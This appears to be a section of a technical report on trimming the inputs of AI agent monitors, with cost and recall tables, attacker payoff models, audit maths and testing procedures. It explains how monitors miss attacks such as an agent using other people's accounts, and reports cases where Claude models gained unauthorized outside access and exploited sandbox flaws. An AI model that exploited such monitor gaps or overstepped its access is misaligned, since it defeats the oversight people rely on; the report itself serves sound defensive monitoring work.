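Google DeepMind uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in user-facing versions of its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested a cascade with two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, and as an attack if the score is above the upper one. Only prompts in between go to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the system also saves money on obvious attacks.

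The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, but the error bars were too wide to be sure of the ranking. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The cost fits the lower figure better, unless those prompts were unusually short.

The researchers also measured errors separately for different kinds of traffic. The "attention probe" in the table averages the parts of a prompt, giving more weight to those that seem more relevant. The "windowed probe", which the researchers chose for the cascade, takes this average within short stretches of text and uses the highest result.

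| Error | Attention probe | Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | Windowed probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless short security questions flagged | 10.1% | 7.0% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 10.0% | 9.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 87.9% | 1.3% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
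| Attacks over several turns missed | 35.9% | 29.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Weighted overall error | 3.5% | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The attention probe missed nearly nine in ten attacks in long prompts, yet its overall error was slightly lower than that of a smaller language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, at 3.7%. The overall measure weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, and long attacks are only one of several kinds. A designer who chose a first stage by overall error could therefore build this weakness into the cascade, because Flash would receive only the long attacks whose probe scores reached the middle band.

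Training on long prompts solved the problem but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The windowed probe solved most of it without long training examples, because it doesn't average a suspicious passage with hundreds of thousands of harmless words. It still missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks as Flash did, and a cascade can recover only the ones the probe scores as uncertain.

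### Reading an input only when an action calls for it

Claude Code's auto mode uses a two-stage cascade to check an agent's actions before they run, and both stages lack the same inputs. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations to keep the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and the tool results because they can contain planted instructions. Restoring both lowered the classifier's performance on a test of actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

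The second stage receives the same text as the first, except for a final instruction to reason carefully, so the system can reuse nearly all the work of processing the text. On 10,000 real actions, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the full cascade 0.4%. On 52 real actions that went too far, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

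The second stage can't correct mistakes caused by the missing inputs. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, neither stage can determine whether the agent found the job's name in a tool result or made it up.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes giving a classifier some evidence only for the actions where it is relevant. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes to code, the classifier now receives the repository's current status. Before the agent sends code elsewhere, the classifier checks whether the destination is public or private. After Anthropic added this kind of context and rules about handling data, the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks from Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed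 about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic made several changes together, so these results don't show how much each input contributed.

A designer could do the same with the access log by giving it to the monitor only when the agent enters a password or switches accounts. This works if those actions appear in the agent's commands. But Family C leaves almost no trace outside the log, so something still has to check the log to catch it.

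### A fixed rule or a compressed version

An ordinary program can check every log for one pattern with very little compute. For family C, it could look for any account that doesn't belong to the person who assigned the task. When it finds one, it can alert a reviewer directly or send the transcript, with its full log, to the second stage.

Suppose the rule matches 90% of family C and 0.5% of harmless transcripts. Sending every match to the second stage raises the cascade's maximum catch rate for the family from 10% to at least 90%. That stage costs $95 per 1,000 transcripts, so this adds about $0.48 per 1,000 transcripts screened. Sending the matches straight to reviewers would give them about 5,000 false alarms per million transcripts.

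A rule catches only what its writer thought of, and a poor rule can make a monitor worse. When Majhi and colleagues put their keyword filter in front of a classifier, the classifier's F1 score on familiar kinds of attack fell from 0.968 to 0.909. Rules that exempt actions from monitoring can also let harm through. Auto mode allows file reads and edits within the project without running the classifier. This saves time and money, but the classifier can't catch harm done entirely through those actions. Anthropic relies on version control to let people review the edits later.

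Compression lets the monitor see part of the input every time. Apollo Research found that compressing a monitor's instructions usually did less harm than deleting sections, although the loss varied between kinds of failure. The designer can choose what to preserve from an access log. A program that lists every account once, with the number of times the agent used it, keeps the evidence of family C even if the suspicious account appears only once. A language model's summary might omit that account as a minor detail.

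*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* includes a monitor that compresses its input by having one model copy out relevant passages for another to score. This takes two model calls for each message from the agent, and the first model still reads the full text, so it saves money only if that model is cheap. It also has the same limit as a cascade, because the second model can't score a passage that the first one left out.

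### Random full-input audits

In a random audit, the full monitor reads a share s of all transcripts, whether or not they look suspicious, and the trimmed monitor reads the rest. If the full monitor's recall on a family is r, and m attacks from that family occur independently, the chance that the audit catches at least one is:

1 − (1 − s × r)^m

The table assumes that r is 0.9.

| Share audited | 1 attack | 5 attacks | 20 attacks | 100 attacks |
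|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 4% | 17% | 60% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 21% | 60% | 99% |
| 25% | 22.5% | 72% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

Audits are therefore useful against repeated misconduct, such as an agent that regularly borrows other people's accounts, but they give little protection against a single catastrophic act. If 5% of transcripts are audited, the first attack caught is, on average, the 22nd. A 90% chance of catching one particular attack would require auditing every transcript.

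Audits can also come too late to prevent harm. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* counts a flag as timely only if it comes between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attacker's goal. This window had a median length of 10 messages for one type of attack and 2 for another. A nightly audit would miss nearly all of these windows.

The formula assumes independence, which can make audits look better than they are. Suppose r is 0.9 because the full monitor always catches nine of the attack's ten versions and never catches the tenth. If an attacker picks one version at random and keeps using it, the chance of catching at least one of 20 attacks is 58%, slightly below the formula's 60%. But that chance can never exceed 90%, however many attacks follow.

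The sampling also has to keep related transcripts together. If the monitor can detect an attack only by comparing two transcripts, a 5% sample of individual transcripts will include both just 0.25% of the time. Sampling whole accounts or projects avoids this problem.

A designer can also audit some work more heavily. If family C can occur only in the 10% of transcripts where agents have access to sensitive accounts, the designer can use the whole 5% budget there and audit half of them. The chance of catching a single attack then rises from 4.5% to 45%. This leaves the other transcripts unaudited, so it depends on knowing where the attacks can happen.

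Gaps in coverage differ from random sampling because an attacker can stay inside them. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI's monitor of internal coding agents reads the full conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool results, and that less than 0.1% of traffic falls outside it. That is far better coverage than a 5% audit, but the uncovered traffic comes mainly from custom or local set-ups, and repeated attacks from an uncovered set-up would never reach the monitor.

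Outsiders need both s and r to judge an audit. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment and the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review. The share that reaches human review is a better estimate of r than the share the monitor flags, because later filters can discard flagged transcripts. If those filters discard half the attacks the monitor flagged, r falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and the chance of catching at least one of 20 attacks in a 5% audit falls from 60% to 37%.

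### Storing an input unread

The designer can also keep collecting the log without having any monitor read it. This uses storage and reduces privacy somewhat, and it won't raise an alert. But once something else arouses suspicion, staff can search the stored logs for that attack and for earlier ones like it.

Such a search can take months and still miss things. Anthropic's search for agents that had reached the open internet at first missed a January incident because the AI agents doing the search overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, starting with a scan for simple signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. If Anthropic had deleted the transcripts after 30 days, this search could not have found the January incident.

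The raw input is worth storing even if the monitor records its own flags. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that stopped Anthropic's safeguards from blocking exchanges or recording flags. The setting affected about 133 million exchanges before April 2026, and anyone looking for dangerous ones afterwards had to go back to the raw transcripts.

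Searching stored records can also uncover problems before anyone reports an attack. Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts from recent internal evaluations and found several mistakes in how it had isolated the models, some of which the models had exploited. It also built a classifier that blocks escape attempts as they happen. A designer could similarly search old access logs to find which fixed rule to run on new ones.

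### Comparing the options

The table shows each option applied to the access log, assuming a monitor catches 90% of family C with the log and 10% without it.

| Option | Running cost | Delay | Recall on family C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the log every time | Full cost | None beyond the monitor's own | 90% |
| Cascade whose first stage lacks the log | First stage, plus escalation share × second stage | Short | At most the share escalated, here 10% |
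| Cascade with a fixed rule on the log | The same, plus a small cost for extra escalations | Short | Up to 90% if the rule matches 90% of the family; little gain on versions it doesn't match |
| Read the log only for certain actions | Depends on how common those actions are | Short | High if the agent's commands reveal those actions; otherwise little gain |
| Compressed log | Preparing and reading a shorter input | Short | Up to 90% if the suspicious account survives compression |
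| Random audit of 5% | Trimmed monitor, plus about 5% of the full monitor's cost | Until the audit runs; many attacks may pass first | About 14% per attack, since the trimmed monitor still catches 10% of the rest |
| Store the log unread | Storage, plus any later search | Days to months, if anyone searches | 10% at the time; more only after a search |
| Delete the log | None | No later search possible | 10% |

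## Testing the trimmed monitor with attacks

Before the company relies on a trimmed monitor, someone has to find out what it misses. The easiest check is to rerun the old test attacks and compare overall recall before and after the cut. That comparison weights each attack family by its share of the test set, and those weights are wrong if an attacker chooses which attack to make.

### When the attacker picks the family

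When attack families are weighted as in the test set, the monitor without the access log has an overall recall of 0.937. But an attacker who learns that the monitor no longer reads the log can choose to make only family C attacks, on which recall is 0.10. Recall on the worst family is the lowest that any mix of known families can produce, so an informed attacker pushes overall recall towards it.

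*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats detection as a game between a classifier and an adversary. In its main example, standard spam filters worked well at first and then got worse because spammers changed their emails in response. Methods for data that changes over time don't solve this, because they don't account for changes caused by the classifier itself. A designer who estimates family C's share from last year's attacks has the same problem, because attackers chose those attacks when last year's monitor was in place.

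In the game, the defender pays to measure each feature and leaves out those worth less than they cost, the same tradeoff a designer makes when trimming a monitor. The adversary pays to disguise features, and does so only if the total cost is less than the gain from going undetected. The adversary doesn't need to disguise features that the defender doesn't measure. Dropping a feature therefore saves the defender money but may also make an attack cheaper, and a designer who selects features using past data accounts only for the saving.

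The same reasoning applies to a choice between attack families. Suppose an attacker gains g if the monitor misses the attack, loses l if the monitor catches it, and pays wₖ to prepare an attack from family k. If Rₖ is the monitor's recall on that family:

Attacker's expected payoff = (1 − Rₖ) × g − Rₖ × l − wₖ

With g = 100 and l = 50, every attack family has a negative payoff against the full monitor, even before subtracting anything for preparation. The payoff is −42.5 for family A and −35 for families B and C. Without the log, family C's payoff rises to 85 on the same basis. Removing the log could therefore increase the number of attacks as well as change their mix.

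The attacker won't always choose the family with the lowest recall, because another may be easier to prepare or achieve more. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) likewise model an attacker who faces a trade-off in adapting to the classifier in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*. The lowest family recall is better read as a limit that results could approach than as a forecast.

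Even that limit covers only the attack families on the designer's list. Intrusion detection researchers call the assumption that such a list is complete the closed-world assumption. Experience in their field gives little reason to make it, since new intrusions keep getting past defences built against old ones. Recall on an unlisted family could be lower than on any family in the test results.

### What attackers know, and how accidents differ

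Many attackers will never learn which inputs a monitor reads, but that secrecy is hard to count on. Anthropic has published which parts of a session its auto-mode classifier reads, and an agent that works on a company's code may have access to the monitor's configuration. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the classifier perfectly, but they also show that an attacker can efficiently learn enough about some simple classifiers to attack them.

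A designer can allow for partial knowledge. If a share u of attacks comes from people or agents who know about the cut and can exploit it, and the rest follow the test set's proportions:

Expected recall = (1 − u) × overall recall + u × lowest family recall

This gives 0.937 − 0.837u for the monitor without the access log and 0.918 − 0.018u for the one without the task description. The two are equal when u is about 0.023. If all misses do the same harm, dropping the log is better only if fewer than about 1 attack in 43 comes from someone who knows about the gap and can use it.

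A monitor also has to catch accidental failures, which happen without anyone looking for gaps in it. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes plain mistakes among the things that overseers need to detect. In the four incidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The incidents began with a misconfiguration that connected the models to the open internet, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access.

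Past frequencies are a reasonable guide to failures like these, provided they come from real incidents and not from the attacks the red team happened to write. All four incidents happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, so the frequencies can still change suddenly if one faulty set-up makes a rare kind of failure common for a while.

### Fixing the rule before the results

Before running the attacks, the designer should write down the decision rule. It should specify the trimmed monitor being tested, the false-positive rate, the number of attacks, the lowest acceptable recall for each attack family, and what will happen if recall for any family falls below that minimum.

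It is better to accept the cut only if the results show that recall is above the minimum, so that a shortage of attacks counts against the cut. If the designer instead accepts the cut unless the test finds a statistically significant loss, a smaller test makes a harmful cut more likely to pass. Suppose the cut lowers recall on one family of attacks from 0.90 to 0.70, and the designer tries each monitor on a separate set of ten attacks. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, would detect the fall only about 6% of the time, so the designer would accept the cut about 94% of the time.

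The designer should name one trimmed monitor before the final test, because the best of several results is partly luck. If five candidates each have a true recall of 0.80 on a family of attacks, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one catches ten attacks out of ten is 43%. The designer should use one set of attacks to choose among candidates and another for the final test.

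The full and trimmed monitors then read the same cases, each with its own threshold set to produce the same false-positive rate. Matching these rates accurately takes more harmless transcripts than designers might expect. If a monitor flags 1% of 1,000 harmless transcripts, or about ten, its true false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. With 10,000, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%. If the rates are matched too loosely, a monitor can seem to have kept its recall when it is only flagging more transcripts, harmful and harmless alike. The designer should also check the chosen thresholds on harmless transcripts that were not used to set them.

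The results should list the number of attacks in each family and how many each monitor caught. Counts are better than percentages here because "90%" could mean nine attacks out of ten or 270 out of 300. Using the same attacks for both monitors also allows the paired comparison described earlier. The largest drop in detection for any family, from the full monitor to the trimmed one, is the worst-family importance of everything the designer removed.

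### Holding back whole families

If the designer splits the attacks at random into one set for choosing inputs and another for testing the monitor, every family of attacks appears in both sets. The test then measures how the monitor handles new examples of familiar attacks. The designer has to keep whole families out of the first set to test how the monitor handles unfamiliar ones.

Suppose the designer holds back family C. The access log then scores zero, so the designer cuts it. The same would happen if the red team had written no such attacks. The loss shows up only in the final test, when the trimmed monitor catches one family C attack in ten.

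The designer must not use the held-back family to select inputs or tune the monitor. If the designer kept the log because of family C, or the monitor's prompt includes a worked example from family C, good recall on family C shows only that the monitor handles a danger the designer already knew about. Families that leave nearly the same traces should also be held back together, or the designer will have already seen attacks much like the ones in the test.

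With ten attack families, the designer can hold back two at a time and repeat the whole procedure five times, so that each family is unseen once. This measures how well the trimming method works on unfamiliar attacks. It doesn't measure the final monitor, which the designer will usually build using all ten families. If the selected inputs differ across the five rounds, the selection depends heavily on which attacks the red team happened to think of. Once the designer has changed the monitor in response to a held-back family, that family is no longer unseen, and the next test needs a new one.

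### A red team that knows about the cut

Existing attacks, even held-out ones, were written by people who didn't know which inputs the designer would remove. A separate red team should therefore get the list of removed inputs and the trimmed monitor's instructions, and build new harmful cases whose main evidence would have appeared in those inputs. Each case then goes to both the full and the trimmed monitor.

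| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Both monitors flag the case | The remaining inputs hold enough evidence |
| Only the full monitor flags it | The cut caused the miss |
| Neither flags it | The gap existed before the cut |
| Only the trimmed monitor flags it | The removed input was distracting the monitor, or the verdict varies between runs |

A case that neither monitor flags still needs attention, but restoring the input won't fix it. Repeating each run a few times helps separate real differences from random ones.

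The designer should report these results separately from the rest of the test set, because the red team built the cases to find the trimmed monitor's weakest point. The results roughly estimate the recall an informed attacker would face after a similar amount of work, so the designer should also report how much work the red team did. Finding nothing in two days is much weaker evidence than finding nothing in three weeks, the time METR's staff member spent on Anthropic's pipeline.

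### How many attacks the test needs

When a monitor catches every attack in a sample, its true miss rate may still be well above zero. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent attacks is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

Upper bound on the miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Attacks in the family | Upper bound after no misses | Upper bound after one miss |
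|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

A monitor that catches ten out of ten attacks from a family of attacks could still miss a quarter of that family. To show that its miss rate is below 10%, the monitor has to catch 29 attacks out of 29, and to show that it is below 1%, 299 out of 299. Testing 40 families would take 1,160 attacks at the first standard and nearly 12,000 at the second. Few red teams could write 12,000 good attacks, so a designer may want to apply the stricter standard only to the families that could do the most harm.

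A rule that allows no misses will also reject some good monitors. A monitor that catches 98% of the attacks in a family has a 44% chance of missing at least one in a test of 29. If the designer instead uses 46 attacks and allows one miss, passing still supports a miss rate below 10%, and the same monitor's chance of failing drops to about 23%.

A designer comparing the full and trimmed monitors may want an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 0.90 to 0.70, at the usual 5% significance level. This takes about 62 attacks for each monitor if they are tested on separate sets. If both are tested on the same attacks, about 39 are enough, provided the only verdicts that change are on attacks the full monitor caught and the trimmed one missed. If verdicts also change at random, the designer needs more attacks.

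These figures all assume that the attacks are independent, but red teams often write one attack and then vary it. Suppose 300 attacks consist of 30 originals with ten versions each, and results for versions of the same original have a correlation of 0.5. The usual adjustment divides 300 by 1 + 9 × 0.5, which gives the equivalent of about 55 independent attacks. If the monitor misses none of them, the upper bound on its miss rate is then about 5%, not 1%. A designer can therefore learn more from 30 distinct attacks than from 100 variations on three.

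### Following a flagged case to a human decision

A flag prevents nothing until someone acts on it. The designer should therefore follow each test attack through the later filters to a reviewer's decision:

End-to-end recall = share flagged × share of those that reach a reviewer × share of those that the reviewer escalates

If the three shares are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the whole pipeline catches about half the attacks. The middle share may be the most doubtful. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and that people read about 50, so the filters in between have to pick out the right one in every 2,000.

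Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers at Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not extensively evaluated its summarization and human review steps, and OpenAI listed reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

Trimming can weaken this last step even if the monitor still flags the attack. Suppose the monitor flags a family C attack because one command looks odd. A reviewer who can open the access log will see another employee's account, but one who sees only the trimmed record may reasonably close the case. Reviewers in the test should get the same material they would have in normal work.

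Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the whole pipeline by planting known flaws in agents' activity and counting how many get past both monitors and people. They cite two precedents in US regulation. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must test samples whose correct results they don't know. Reviewers may be more careful when they suspect a test, so the results probably look better than ordinary performance.

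Such a test is slow when there are few reviewers. If a team reads 50 transcripts a week and five of them are planted, collecting 30 results takes six weeks and uses a tenth of the team's attention. Collecting 300 takes more than a year. So for most families, there will be much less evidence about human review than about the monitor.

The test should also record times. Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into the time from action to flag, from flag to review, and from review to a fix. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A trimmed monitor that saved a minute of computing time would have made little difference there, but if it produced many more false alarms, it could have lengthened the wait for a reviewer.

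### GovAI's findings and recommendations

GovAI examined how Anthropic and OpenAI check the monitoring of their internal agents. Both companies create synthetic attacks, which are transcripts containing the kind of harmful action a misaligned model might take, and see whether the monitor flags them. GovAI concluded that outsiders can't judge how effective either system is overall from what the companies have published.

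Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks survive the later filters and reach a person. The second stage passed on four of the five planted transcripts described earlier, which gives some indication, but that result is compatible with a true pass rate as low as 34%. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. As GovAI points out, this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

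GovAI recommends that companies do five things:

1. Report the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment.
2. Report the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review.
3. Report the share of those that reviewers escalate.
4. Report the time between an attack and its detection.
5. Make synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks they stand in for.

The second and third shares multiply to give the end-to-end recall in the formula above, so publishing both would fill the largest gap. But none of the five recommendations calls for results by attack family, or for a comparison of results before and after the monitor's inputs change. A company could drop access logs from its monitor's inputs, follow all five recommendations, and still publish figures that barely show the loss of family C. Outside evaluators should ask for the second and third shares for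 each attack family, for both the trimmed and full monitors.

### How closely synthetic attacks resemble real ones

GovAI's fifth recommendation is the hardest to follow, because hardly anyone has real attacks to compare with. The way evaluators generate synthetic attacks can greatly change the result. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found that one monitor's miss rate on the same set of tasks ranged from under 1% to 23%, depending on the method they used.

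Trimming adds the risk that artificial material can distort an input's measured importance. If a red team invents the access logs for its attacks while the harmless transcripts come with real ones, the monitor may learn to recognize invented logs. The log would then look essential in testing but help little in practice. If the red team instead describes an attack very clearly in the agent's commands, the log looks redundant, even though a real attack of the same kind might leave its only clear trace in the log.

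One remedy is to build a harmless version of each attack, with the same tools, the same style and an equally artificial log, but with a permitted account instead of the borrowed one. If the monitor flags both, it is reacting to something other than the harm. Another is to insert the harmful step into a real transcript, as Apollo Research did when it tested the automatic reviewers in Claude Code and Codex. The surrounding work is then real, but the attack is still someone's guess at what a real one would look like.

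Real cases are a useful check, but they are few and unrepresentative. For example, Anthropic's wider search of its transcripts found all four known incidents again. By the formula above, finding four out of four gives an upper bound of 53% on the miss rate. Anthropic already knew what those incidents looked like when it ran the search, so even that bound may be too low.

Known cases also tend to be the ones that are easier to find. To test a monitor that detects cheating, AISI used examples that its staff had identified by hand, and it treated the monitor's later counts as lower bounds because the monitor might miss other cases. Designers should likewise treat recall on known incidents as a minimum standard. A trimmed monitor fails if it misses any known incident, but even one that catches them all may miss attacks that are harder to find.

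### When to test again

A test result applies to one combination of agent, tools and monitor. The table lists changes that should lead to a new test.

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| A new monitored model | The traces that its actions and reasoning leave | The same attack tasks, with new transcripts from the new model |
| New tools or permissions | The list of attack families | Every family that could use them, and new cases from the informed red team |
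| A new monitor model, prompt or setting | The importance scores and the threshold | The stored test transcripts, with the removed inputs restored and then removed again |
| An incident | The belief that the test set covers real failures | The incident as a new family, with and without the removed inputs |

Retesting takes the least work when the monitor changes, because the designer can replay stored transcripts. The retest is still necessary when the new monitor is stronger, because importance scores can change with the model and its settings, as they did in Apollo Research's prompt experiments.

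Testing the monitor on a new model requires new transcripts, since the old ones show only how the previous model behaved. Changing models is especially risky if the access log was removed from the monitor's inputs because the agent's written reasoning seemed to contain the same information. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the visible reasoning of frontier models is becoming less informative.

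New tools can create a family of attacks that nobody has tested. If an agent can now send email, it has a new way to move confidential data out of the company, and the inputs that caught family B may not show it. The designer should repeat the informed red team's exercise before giving agents the new tool, rather than wait for the next scheduled test.

An incident at another company can be as good a reason to retest a monitor as an incident at one's own. According to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The earliest incident the review found had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic later paused its higher-risk training environments for unreleased models for several weeks while it built a classifier to monitor them, and kept some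 paused until staff could review them by hand.

After an incident, the designer should run both the full and the trimmed monitor on the transcript. If only the full monitor flags it, removing the input caused the miss, and the designer should restore that input while the team looks for similar cases. The designer can make this comparison only if the company has kept storing the removed input for at least as long as the incident went unnoticed.
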